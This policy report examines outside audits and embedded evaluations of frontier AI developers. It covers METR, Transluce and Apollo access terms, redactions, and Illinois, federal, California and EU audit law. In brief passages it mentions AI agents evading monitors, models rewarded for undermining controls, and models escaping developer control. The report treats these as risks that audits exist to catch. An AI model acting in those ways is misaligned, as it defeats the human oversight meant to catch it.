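A developer might claim that it monitors all the AI agents working on its own code. An AAL-1 audit covers a particular system for a limited time and relies heavily on information from the company. The auditor could test whether the monitor catches bad behaviour by the agents the company has identified. An AAL-2 audit requires more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the company. The auditor might choose which logs to read, interview staff and check whether some teams run agents outside the monitoring system.

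At AAL-3, the auditor would assume even less and examine more of the company's systems and procedures. AAL-4 means continuous verification that can rule out significant deception. The auditor would have to establish that the company had no secret agents, which is hard to do from records the company selected.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the baseline for frontier AI because it matches the best current practice, though most outside testing would have to improve to reach it. They think the most advanced developers should aim to reach AAL-2 soon. AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't yet technically or organisationally feasible, and costs rise with each level, so it would make little sense to require the highest level of everyone.

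Because companies keep changing their systems, Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to state the conditions under which its conclusions hold, and to lapse automatically when those conditions change. If the developer in the example replaced its monitor, the auditor's finding about the old one would expire.

### The case for limiting access

Developers have good reasons to be careful about what they give outside testers. A version of a model without safeguards would help a dishonest tester carry out a cyberattack. A list of a filter's weaknesses would be just as useful to anyone who stole it from an honest tester.

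Even token probabilities can reveal trade secrets. In its last step, a language model turns an internal list of, say, 8,000 numbers into scores for 100,000 possible tokens. The scores can therefore vary in only 8,000 independent ways. Someone who collects the full scores for 10,000 prompts can count the independent patterns and work out the width of the model's internal layer. With activations and gradients, a tester might be able to reconstruct parts of the model.

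Testers who work for several developers may also unintentionally pass knowledge from one to another. This is a practical concern because METR now has staff working inside both Anthropic and OpenAI.

Most of the protections are familiar from other industries. Testers can run white-box experiments through a controlled interface that keeps the model's weights on the developer's servers. They can read sensitive files on site, using temporary accounts that give them access only to what they need and record what they open. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, or having an AI system summarise what auditors can't see directly, though auditors who rely on the summary would have to trust that system.

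Two newer methods rely less on trust. A secure enclave is a sealed part of a computer that runs an agreed program on data the computer's operator can't read. With one, a tester could run secret questions on a secret model without either side seeing the other's material. A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer show that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the inputs. Charnock and colleagues caution that such tools must become more efficient before testers can depend on them for large models.

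The paper concludes that developers can probably manage the risks of AL2. OpenAI and Anthropic have already given British and American government testers details of their safeguards' design and known weaknesses. Security is a stronger reason to withhold unrestricted white-box access. Giving testers more time with a version they already have adds little risk, so security is a weak reason to refuse it.

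### Testers inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access, and OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar pledge. Testers who work in the developer's offices can examine more material while it stays under the developer's security. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that such assessments be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every three months and a clear way to escalate concerns.

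Anthropic and OpenAI have set quite different terms for outside assessors. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes the arrangement at Anthropic. OpenAI has agreed a separate scope with each of its four assessors, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes one of these agreements in unusual detail.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
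|---|---|---|
| Access | Six people, with internal tools and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Six weeks with a handful of models, selected internal tests, and transcripts from past training and testing |
| Control of findings | METR publishes them, and Anthropic has no veto | Transluce controls its report but can't publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require it for set categories of information, and decides what falls within them | OpenAI can request it for intellectual property and other non-public information |

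Transluce's access spans more than one level. It can read the models' raw reasoning, which AL1 allows, and a large number of internal transcripts, which Charnock and colleagues place at AL3. It can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will report what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions.

Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Safety researchers told NPR that the programme fell far short of what OpenAI had promised (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but agrees that the pilot doesn't meet Altman's pledge. OpenAI presents the pilot as fulfilling the White House Accord, in which companies promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators. That may be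 true, since the Accord's promise is weaker than Altman's.

The ban on publishing results about internal models is the most serious restriction. If the worst risks arise before release, as Apollo argues, these results may be the most important ones. Transluce will give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so people with some authority over OpenAI will see them, but the public won't.

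Other assessors have different terms. Apollo Research will examine whether training rewards models for undermining controls, whether tests can provoke this behaviour, whether it happens in internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. OpenAI has agreed that Apollo can publicly explain the limits on its work. Anthropic gives METR more access and broader rights to publish than it gives other evaluators.

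OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that the company wants time to fix problems before the public learns of them. Such delays are normal in computer security, where an early report can help attackers. But a finding that a company has broken a promise isn't dangerous to publish. A fixed maximum delay, with a shorter one for findings that attackers can't use, would prevent a developer from holding back bad news until after a launch.

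### When the evidence is redacted

The terms of Anthropic's arrangement look stronger, but readers may still be able to check very little. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research, which nobody could measure by testing a model from outside. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

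Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. A company concerned about safety might well want to prevent that, but a company protecting its commercial lead would give the same reason. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had affected its evidence, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what evidence is missing, but not its contents.

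The chair of a House of Commons committee wrote to Anthropic on November 27 to ask about the redactions. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused to provide the unredacted report or the missing information. White broadly accepts METR's findings that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, and that AI is probably responsible for most of the acceleration. White also accepts that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify.

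METR's published finding is worth more than the developer's own statement, even though outsiders can't check it, because METR saw the evidence and has its reputation at stake. But a legislature that wants to act on the finding has to trust METR, which was very uncertain about how to interpret much of the redacted evidence, and another expert might have interpreted it differently. A second team of testers or a government institute could examine the full evidence in confidence and report whether it reached the same conclusion, without revealing more to competitors than the current report does.

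Redaction isn't always this harmful. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

### Who chooses, pays and dismisses the tester

The Gujarat experiment suggests that auditors report more honestly when the company they inspect neither chooses nor pays them. AI developers still choose most of their outside testers. Anthropic invited METR, and OpenAI picked its four assessors and has to approve each member of Transluce's embedded staff. Vetting for security is reasonable, but a developer could use it to exclude an awkward critic.

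Financial conflicts of interest are less of a problem in some of these arrangements. Transluce and its staff accept no payment from OpenAI, which supplies only computing power, equipment and office space. Anthropic wants its evaluators to hold no equity in the company they assess. But it also works with the consulting firm Accenture, and consultants can have a conflict of interest if they sell other services to the company they are checking, as Arthur Andersen did at Enron. Brundage and colleagues propose requiring testers to disclose all financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs.

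Testers that take no money from a developer can still depend on it for access. Transluce and OpenAI, for example, intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, for which OpenAI will have to grant broader and deeper access. A tester that hopes to be invited back has a reason to soften its criticism. Donors who fund testers may also have their own views and connections.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR clearly is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw. Gyges also considers METR too small for the job and points out that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

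METR's findings are some evidence that it does not simply approve what Anthropic does. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This disagreement is meaningful but fairly mild, and a few reports can't show whether METR would publish something that seriously threatened its relationship with Anthropic.

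Gyges makes a stronger case about dismissal. Anthropic compares its arrangement to resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they supervise. But examiners answer to the government, and a bank can't dismiss them because it dislikes their conclusions. An AI developer that has only made a voluntary promise can end the arrangement, with some harm to its reputation. A contract could increase that harm by fixing the length of the assessment and letting the testers publish the reason if it ends early.

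Testers also need some influence over development decisions. Apollo Research fears that embedded evaluations will achieve little if their findings have little effect on those decisions. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove specific safety claims. If a developer has publicly claimed that its monitor covers all internal agents, it will find it hard to ignore a report that the monitor misses some.

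### Could a clearinghouse choose the testers?

Because developers tend to pick their own testers, the Federation of American Scientists has called for an independent clearinghouse. A clearinghouse could collect fees from developers, assign each assessment to a qualified team and pay that team a fixed rate. Testers would then have no reason to please a developer to get more work. If the clearinghouse also had a second team repeat a random sample of tests, it would have the main safeguards used in Gujarat.

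Random assignment works best when there are many qualified testers. If only three groups can competently test a model's knowledge of biological weapons, the developer knows it will get one of the three, and each of them expects to work with the developer again. A clearinghouse would also concentrate power. Developers could lobby one body more easily than many, and if it adopted a poor method, every tester might have to use it.

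A clearinghouse would also need developers to give its testers access, because even an excellent team will learn little from three days with a public account. Developers would have to agree to standard terms in advance, or a law would have to require those terms. A clearinghouse is therefore more useful for settling who chooses and pays the testers than for settling what they can see. A modest version could start by choosing the next team for companies that already host testers.

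Anthropic aims to publish a proposal by December 15 on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. Public money would make testers less dependent on developers, provided the government didn't also want a particular result.

### Researchers whom nobody invited

Some of the most independent testers have no testing contract with the developer. A university researcher can buy an ordinary account, look for dangerous behaviour and publish the results without giving the developer a chance to redact them. But testing safeguards means trying to break them, which a developer's terms of use may forbid. The developer could close the researcher's account or threaten to sue.

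A "safe harbour" would protect researchers who follow agreed rules, such as leaving other users' data alone and reporting dangerous flaws privately before publishing them. It would need to protect them from account suspensions as well as lawsuits, because automated misuse detection can't easily distinguish a researcher from an attacker. Since an attacker could also claim to be doing research, protection should depend on what people did and whether they reported what they found, not on their job titles.

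Legal protection doesn't give researchers deeper access. A protected researcher can show that a released product gives dangerous advice, but not that the developer knew about it. Open models are a partial exception, since anyone with enough computing power can examine their internal workings, but the developer may still withhold its training data and test records.

Researchers also need models to stay available. If a developer withdraws or changes a model after someone reports a fault, nobody else can repeat the test. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has pointed out that reproducing a test may require the model's weights. A developer that won't release them could keep old versions on its servers for approved researchers.

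### Too few testers

All of these plans would draw on the same pool of safety testers, which numbered a few hundred at the start of 2026. Apollo is sending six staff to OpenAI. If each of the twelve companies that had published safety frameworks by May 2025 hosted four teams of that size, they would need 288 people, which could be most of that pool. Those people would have to stop testing public models and building new evaluations.

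Some safeguards for independence make the shortage of skilled testers worse. People who recently worked at a developer often have the most relevant skills, but a waiting period would temporarily keep them out of auditing. Excluding anyone with friends at an AI company would rule out many of the rest. In a field this small, it makes more sense to bar financial interests and close personal relationships, and to require testers to disclose weaker ties.

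Brundage and colleagues suggest that testing groups form consortia or subcontract specialist work. A group that understands AI agents could hire biologists for one part of an assessment and accountants for another. Automated tools can help with repetitive work such as searching transcripts, though testers would have to check the tools. Standard contracts would save time, because each team currently negotiates its own terms before it can start.

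Developers and funders will have to decide where deep access matters most until there are more testers. GovAI would start with the monitoring of internal agents, the security controls and permissions that limit them, and the alignment of the models. Charnock and colleagues suggest that AL1 might be enough for a minor update or a low-risk model. A few experts with two months and full records could probably learn more about a major new model than a dozen teams with public accounts and a week each.

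## What do laws now require of developers and auditors?

A developer that voluntarily gives METR or Apollo Research access can also withdraw it, unless a law prevents this. By early December 2026, Illinois had passed a law requiring yearly outside audits from 2028, California had passed rules for auditors, and the European Commission could fine developers that failed to evaluate their most capable models properly. A bill that would go further than the state laws was still pending in Congress.

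The laws differ most in what they check. Illinois auditors will check whether a developer followed the rules and kept its own promises. The federal bill would add a check on whether those promises are good enough. California's laws concern the competence and independence of the auditors, and the European rules are mainly about the model.

### Did the developer keep its promises?

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) requires audits of "large frontier developers", defined as companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue of over $500 million in the previous calendar year. From January 1, 2028, these developers must publish a frontier AI framework and follow it. They must also hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they have complied with the framework and the Act's reporting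 rules.

The framework covers only catastrophic risk, defined as the risk of a single incident killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The model must also have contributed in a particular way, for example by giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. The audit would not cover a chatbot that harmed thousands of people one at a time with bad medical advice.

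Suppose a company promises in its framework to test every new model for help with biological weapons before release. The auditor reads the unredacted framework and the test records, and finds that the company released one model two weeks before the tests finished. In the report, the auditor must describe this deviation, give the company's explanation and recommend any improvements. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether a senior person is responsible for the framework and has the power to enforce it. The lead auditor signs the report, which lists everyone who worked on it and any conflicts of interest.

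The auditor can say much less about a weak promise. For instance, the framework must describe the company's approach to using outside testers, but a company could describe a policy of rarely using them and comply with it fully.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company has to publish a summary and a redacted copy. It sends the redacted copy to the state's attorney general and emergency management agency. The company can remove whatever is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, as long as it describes and justifies the redactions. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the Act entitles them only to the redacted version. Like readers of METR's October report on Anthropic, they could end up seeing only the redacted text.

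Auditors get access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the job, though the Act doesn't mention interviews with staff. The company can require them to read documents on its premises and can restrict their note-taking. Auditors must follow generally accepted auditing standards, but none exist yet for frontier AI, so the first auditors will have a lot of freedom to decide what a proper audit involves.

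The Act bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the result. These rules remove the most obvious incentives for a favourable audit. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as plants did under Gujarat's old system, and can hire a more lenient one the following year.

A developer that skips its audit or breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for a later violation. Only the attorney general can sue. For the smallest company under the Act, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, so a published finding that it broke its framework may well hurt it more than the fine.

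The Act doesn't let anyone block a model because it is dangerous. Large developers will need a current disclosure statement to operate a frontier model in Illinois from January 1, 2027, a year before the audits begin. But the statement covers the company's owners, addresses and contacts, and the penalty for not filing it is $1,000 a day.

The rest of the Illinois law closely follows the laws of California and New York. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common model emerging among the states, while Levi and colleagues describe a patchwork. Both descriptions are fair, since the three states share their main definitions and thresholds but only Illinois requires the audit.

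### The federal version of the compliance audit

The main federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, proposed it on July 23, 2026, with five original cosponsors from both parties, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that the sponsors drew the act from a broader bill, the Great American AI Act.

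The bill hasn't become law. On September 10, MLex (2026) described federal AI legislation as stalled. A week later, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, still treats a federal standard as a possible result of November's midterm elections. The details below come from the bill as introduced, and Congress may change them.

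The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) includes a yearly compliance audit much like the Illinois one, with some identical wording. It uses the same 10²⁶ threshold for models but a different test for companies. Over the previous 36 months, a large frontier developer must have had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI. A company that had spent $3 billion on AI and had $100 million in revenue would therefore need only the federal audit, while one with $600 million in yearly revenue that had spent $500 million on AI would need only the Illinois audit.

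Spending is probably a better test than revenue. A company can train a dangerous model long before it earns much from it, and young AI companies often spend far more than they take in.

The federal auditor would also get more access. The developer would have to promptly provide records, staff and systems as well as documents. It could still redact the public report, but it would have to send an unredacted copy to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Penalties could reach $1 million for each day of a violation, such as going without the required auditor.

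If Illinois officials find that federal rules are at least as strict as the Illinois Act, including on outside audits, a developer can comply with the Act by following the federal rules. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own audit rules on frontier developers.

### Are the promises good enough?

The bill's most ambitious part applies only to "very large" developers, defined as those that had over $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI in the previous 36 months. In addition to its compliance auditor, each would have to hire an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body licensed by the Under Secretary. The IVO would carry out an adequacy assessment, judging whether the developer's framework, management, monitoring and safeguards keep catastrophic risk acceptably low. The assessment would also cover models that the developer uses only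 internally.

"Acceptable" means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. The bill has no formula for this, but one approach would be to multiply the cost of a disaster by its probability. Suppose a model is expected to bring $20 billion in benefits but could cause a $10 trillion disaster. If the chance of the disaster is 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is $10 billion and the model passes. If the chance is 1 in 400, the expected loss is $25 billion and it fails. No current evaluation can reliably distinguish between those two probabilities, so much would depend on the IVO's judgement. Developers would also have a reason to claim enormous benefits.

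To get a licence, an organisation would submit a plan to the Under Secretary that sets out its benchmarks and methods, how it will recommend and follow up on corrections, how it will keep up with new technology, and its staff's qualifications. The Under Secretary would have to find that the plan is adequate and that the applicant is independent of the AI industry, which is a stricter condition than independence from one client. A group whose staff have close ties to several developers might struggle to meet this condition, depending on how the Under Secretary defines independence.

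An IVO would report at least once every six months, and more often if it thought the risks required it. Suppose it finishes a report on March 1. It sends the report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't ask for changes before the government sees it. The developer has until March 15 to tell the IVO in writing how it will carry out the recommended corrections. The IVO then has seven days to give its opinion on whether those actions are enough. By March 31 the developer must send the Under Secretary a summary of the findings with that opinion, and publish a redacted version of the report.

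If the IVO decides that a favourable finding no longer holds, it has seven days to send a supplemental report. For example, an update in May might give the model new abilities that lead the IVO to reverse its finding from March. The Under Secretary can also order an extra assessment at any time, perhaps to reproduce a result or to check that the developer made a promised correction.

The IVO would be entitled to prompt access to unredacted records, staff and systems. The developer could impose only narrow security rules, and the report would have to describe any significant limits on what the IVO could see. The government could read the full report and its supporting material on request. If officials thought the public version hid too much, they could ask the Under Secretary to review the redactions within 30 days.

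The pay rules are less complete, because the bill bans result-based pay only for compliance auditors. For IVOs, it leaves conflicts of interest to regulations, which must at least require each IVO to disclose its funding and audit the independence of its staff and leadership. Each developer would still choose its own licensed IVO. The Under Secretary could keep lenient organisations out of the market, but wouldn't assign IVOs to developers at random, as the researchers did with auditors in Gujarat.

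#### Losing a licence

The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence on finding that:

- its plan was materially misleading or inaccurate;
- it departed from the plan in a way that seriously impaired its work;
- a change had compromised its independence from the industry;
- new technology had made its methods obsolete;
- it had failed to meet its other duties under the bill;
- models it had verified didn't keep catastrophic risk acceptably low.

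An IVO can escape the last of these if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to make. This gives it a good reason to look hard for faults, but also to list every conceivable one, because each fault it mentions protects its licence. A developer that received 200 recommendations might find it hard to tell which the IVO considered urgent.

The bill would rely mainly on the threat of losing the licence to keep IVOs careful, because victims could rarely sue. A licensed IVO would be immune from claims over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, unless its wilful misconduct had caused death or serious injury. The victim would have to prove this by "clear and convincing" evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. Without some protection, few organisations might take the work, since a single disaster could bankrupt them.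 But the bill would also protect IVOs that had assessed a model carelessly.

If only three or four organisations had licences, the Under Secretary might also hesitate to revoke one. The bill would have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, report every year on how many IVOs there are, whether they can meet demand and how independent they are.

A shortage could also delay the whole scheme. If the president signed the bill on January 1, 2027, the licensing rules would be due by June 30, and large developers would need a compliance auditor by January 1, 2028. But very large developers would have a year to hire an IVO after the Under Secretary first licensed one with room for new clients. If that happened in October 2027, they would have until October 2028, but their duty to hire one would never begin if nobody qualified.

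#### Who could stop a model

Under the bill, a bad assessment wouldn't automatically delay a release. Regulations would specify when a developer must make a correction. An IVO that believed a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use.

The Secretary could immediately issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days, without warning the developer if the danger left no time to do so. The developer would have ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have to hold it and decide within 30 days of the request. If the developer asked on the tenth day, the decision could come as late as day 40, leaving five days to issue a final order before the provisional one lapsed. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a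 new finding based on current facts. A federal court could overturn it. Violations could bring penalties of $10 million a day, and anyone who deliberately broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

The "imminent" condition is hard to meet. An IVO might find that a developer's safeguards were too weak for next year's models but be unable to show that this year's model was about to cause a disaster. The government could not then issue an emergency order, even though it had the report.

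### Who checks the auditors?

California has first addressed the supply of auditors, with two bills that Governor Gavin Newsom approved in September 2026. *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026), the one on independent verification organizations (IVOs), requires the Government Operations Agency to develop application requirements for IVOs, criteria for choosing them, and procedures for suspending them by January 1, 2028. The agency must also convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

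An IVO in California is an auditor that the agency has designated as having demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must consider the auditor's technical staff, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies it assesses. Those companies may pay the auditor reasonable market rates, but the payment may not depend on the result. Each IVO will report yearly to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on changes in its funding.

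Developers in California don't have to hire an auditor, and the law explicitly does not make an audit a condition of developing or releasing a model. If someone sues a developer over harm from its AI, a court can consider an audit under these standards as evidence, but the audit doesn't decide the case.

Earlier drafts of the bill offered developers much more. In one version described in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), private bodies would have certified models, and courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. This would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification, but also to prefer a lenient certifier. The enacted law avoids that danger but gives developers little reason to take part.

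The other law, AB 1405, covers more auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the same agency must set up a public register by January 1, 2029. From that date, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. A firm that checks whether a developer follows California's transparency law would have to register, but a laboratory that only measures how well a model writes code probably wouldn't, because it isn't assessing legal compliance.

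Registered auditors can't have a financial, business or employment relationship that would reasonably be expected to affect their judgement. They also can't audit systems they helped to build, a rule that addresses one of the problems at Enron. Anyone who in the past 12 months worked in a relevant job at the company being audited can't take part in the audit.

The rule on auditors taking jobs with companies they have audited became weaker as the bill progressed. An earlier version would have made them wait 12 months after the audit. The enacted law bans job talks and offers only while the person is working on the audit. An auditor could therefore ask for a job as soon as the audit ends, and might write a more favourable report with that in mind.

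Licensed accountants who follow their profession's standards count as meeting most of these requirements. Those standards include long-established rules on independence, but accountants would still need technical experts to judge whether a model's safeguards work.

Under AB 1405, the auditor gives its report to the company it examined, and the law doesn't require either of them to publish it. The report must state what the auditor couldn't assess and any gaps in the evidence or access. Members of the public can report misconduct through the agency's website, but most will find it hard to spot misconduct if they can't read the report. The agency can remove an auditor from the register after giving it a chance to respond.

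The Illinois and California dates are also poorly aligned. Illinois audits begin in January 2028, just as California's criteria for IVOs are due and a year before California's register opens. Illinois requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence" but doesn't license them, so developers will largely judge for themselves who is competent. MLex expects more states to follow California next year, which may eventually help. Virginia's HB 797 ordered a study.

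### Testing the model itself

An auditor can do all the checks described so far mainly by reading records and interviewing staff. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, focuses on the model itself. It places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. These developers must evaluate their models, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave, and must reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents.

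The Act allows developers to do this testing with their own staff. The requirement to use outside testers comes from the code of practice for general-purpose models, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, and signatories can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Companies that don't sign, such as Meta, which declined in 2025, have to show compliance in some other way.

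Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test a model for systemic risks, alongside their own tests. They don't need the independent evaluation if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process. Broadly, this means it scores no higher on the relevant benchmarks and creates no new ways of causing serious harm. A cheaper version of an existing model might qualify for the exemption, but a more capable flagship model shouldn't.

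A signatory is also excused from outside evaluation if it looks for qualified evaluators early enough and fails to appoint any. As an example of a proper search, the code gives a public call that stays open for 20 business days. A search might fail because qualified testers are scarce, or because the developer offered terms that no good tester would accept. The developer has to justify the lack of outside evaluation to the Commission's AI Office, which could ask what terms it offered and who applied.

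The AI Office receives the developer's report on each model, including any reports by outside evaluators. The public gets a summary only where necessary to assess or reduce the risks. Signatories also agree to give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to the model after its release, including to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the "similarly safe" exemption applies.

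These duties began on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from August 2, 2026. Developers have until August 2, 2027 to make older models comply. The Commission can now test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and can demand the access they need. It can ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine a developer that refuses. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million, hundreds of times the largest penalty for a single violation in Illinois.

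In the United States, the Massachusetts Senate has backed a provision that would require outside testing of models. Members of the two chambers are still trying to agree on a common text in conference. If the provision isn't law when the current legislature dissolves on January 5, 2027, its supporters will have to start again.

### The laws side by side

| Law | Who is covered | What is checked | How often | Who sees the report | Who can stop a release |
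|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315, audits from 2028 | Developers with a model above 10²⁶ operations and yearly revenue over $500 million | Compliance with the Act and the developer's framework | Yearly | State officials and the public, with redactions | Nobody, under this Act |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405, from 2028 and 2029 | Auditors | Their expertise, methods and independence | On application, with yearly reports from IVOs | The audited company gets the audit report | Nobody, under these laws |
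| FRONTIER Act, large developers (proposed) | Developers with a model above 10²⁶ operations, over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months | Compliance with the developer's framework | Yearly | The Under Secretary in full, the public with redactions | The Secretary of Commerce, if the risk is imminent |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developers (proposed) | As above, but with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Adequacy of the framework, monitoring and safeguards | At least every six months | The Under Secretary in full, the public with redactions | The Secretary of Commerce, if the risk is imminent |
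| EU AI Act and code of practice, enforceable since August 2026 | Developers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | The model's risks and safeguards | For each new model, unless exempt | The AI Office, with a public summary where necessary | The European Commission |

### Does 10²⁶ operations still identify the most dangerous models?

Lawmakers based their thresholds on computing power because that makes them easy to apply. A developer can estimate the computing power before training starts, and an auditor can check it against the company's records. A threshold based on what a model can do would depend on tests whose results vary with the prompt, the scaffold and the budget.

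A common rule of thumb is that the first stage of training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token of text. A model with 500 billion parameters and 30 trillion tokens would need 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³), or 9 × 10²⁵ operations, just under the American threshold. Illinois and the FRONTIER Act also count later training. If the developer spent another 2 × 10²⁵ operations on reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, the total would be 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the model would be covered.

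In December 2026, Anthropic reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Some of these models had advanced the frontier, but they are not frontier models under the American definitions.

Anthropic would probably still be audited. One model above the threshold is enough to make its developer a frontier developer, and Anthropic's statement that "most" of its models were below it suggests that at least one wasn't. But in Illinois, a company's framework and transparency reports have to cover only its frontier models. For other models, the Act only encourages developers to report safety incidents. A company could therefore pass its audit every year while its most capable model remained outside the framework. A developer whose models all stayed below 10²⁶ would need no audit,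 however dangerous they were.

The FRONTIER Act has the same gap, including in its emergency powers. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model only if it is above the threshold or derived from a model already under an order.

Developers may be able to stay below the training compute threshold without making their models weaker. One way is to train a small model on the answers of a much larger one. The definitions are unclear on whether the larger model's training counts towards the total. Another is to use more computing power when the model answers questions, which doesn't count because it isn't training. A larger token budget can improve performance considerably, so a model under the threshold with a large budget might do better than a model over it with a small one.

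Better training methods will widen the gap. If a certain level of hacking skill takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations today and the computing needed halves every year, the same skill would take 10²⁶ operations next year and 5 × 10²⁵ the year after. By then, the law would no longer cover a model just as dangerous as today's.

The FRONTIER Act would require the Under Secretary to review the threshold at least every two years and consider advances in efficiency, but it would allow only increases, even though greater efficiency is a reason to lower the threshold. Allowing only increases protects small companies and universities from suddenly coming under the law as computing gets cheaper. But the revenue and spending tests already exempt them from the framework and audit duties, so a lower threshold would mainly add transparency reports and incident reporting.

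Europe's threshold is ten times lower, and its rules are more flexible. The Commission can raise or lower the threshold, and it can designate a model below it as posing a systemic risk if the model's abilities are comparable to those of models above it. A developer can also argue that a model above the threshold doesn't pose such a risk. Anthropic's statement doesn't show how many of its models exceeded 10²⁵ operations, so we can't tell from it whether the European threshold is low enough.

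American lawmakers could close much of the gap without a perfect numerical threshold. The law could cover companies based on their spending, then require each company's framework to include any model at least as capable as those it already covers. Developers would have to compare their own models with one another, which they already do before every launch. Auditors would have to check those comparisons, because a developer could choose benchmarks that make its new model look weak.

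For now, outsiders can't easily tell which models the American laws cover. Anthropic wrote that public estimates of the computing used to train its models have typically been too high, and Illinois doesn't require developers to include the actual figure in their transparency reports. A developer that decides a model falls below the computing threshold doesn't have to publish its calculation.

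## Should testing be voluntary, required by law or done by governments?

A government that wants outsiders to test AI models can ask developers to agree to testing, require them by law to hire private auditors, or test the models itself. The United States is trying all three. The largest developers have signed a voluntary pact with the White House, Illinois will require audits from 2028, and CAISI tests models before release. Voluntary and government testing overlap, because CAISI can test an unreleased model only if its developer agrees.

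### Voluntary testing

The best argument for voluntary testing is that it can start quickly. Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators deeper access in September 2026, and both had chosen assessors by the end of November. But in Illinois, the audit requirement takes effect almost 18 months after the law was signed.

The two sides can also change the terms as they learn. If Apollo Research finds halfway through its placement that it needs a different kind of record, it can ask OpenAI for it that week, while a legislature might take a year to amend a definition. This flexibility is especially useful while testers are still working out their methods.

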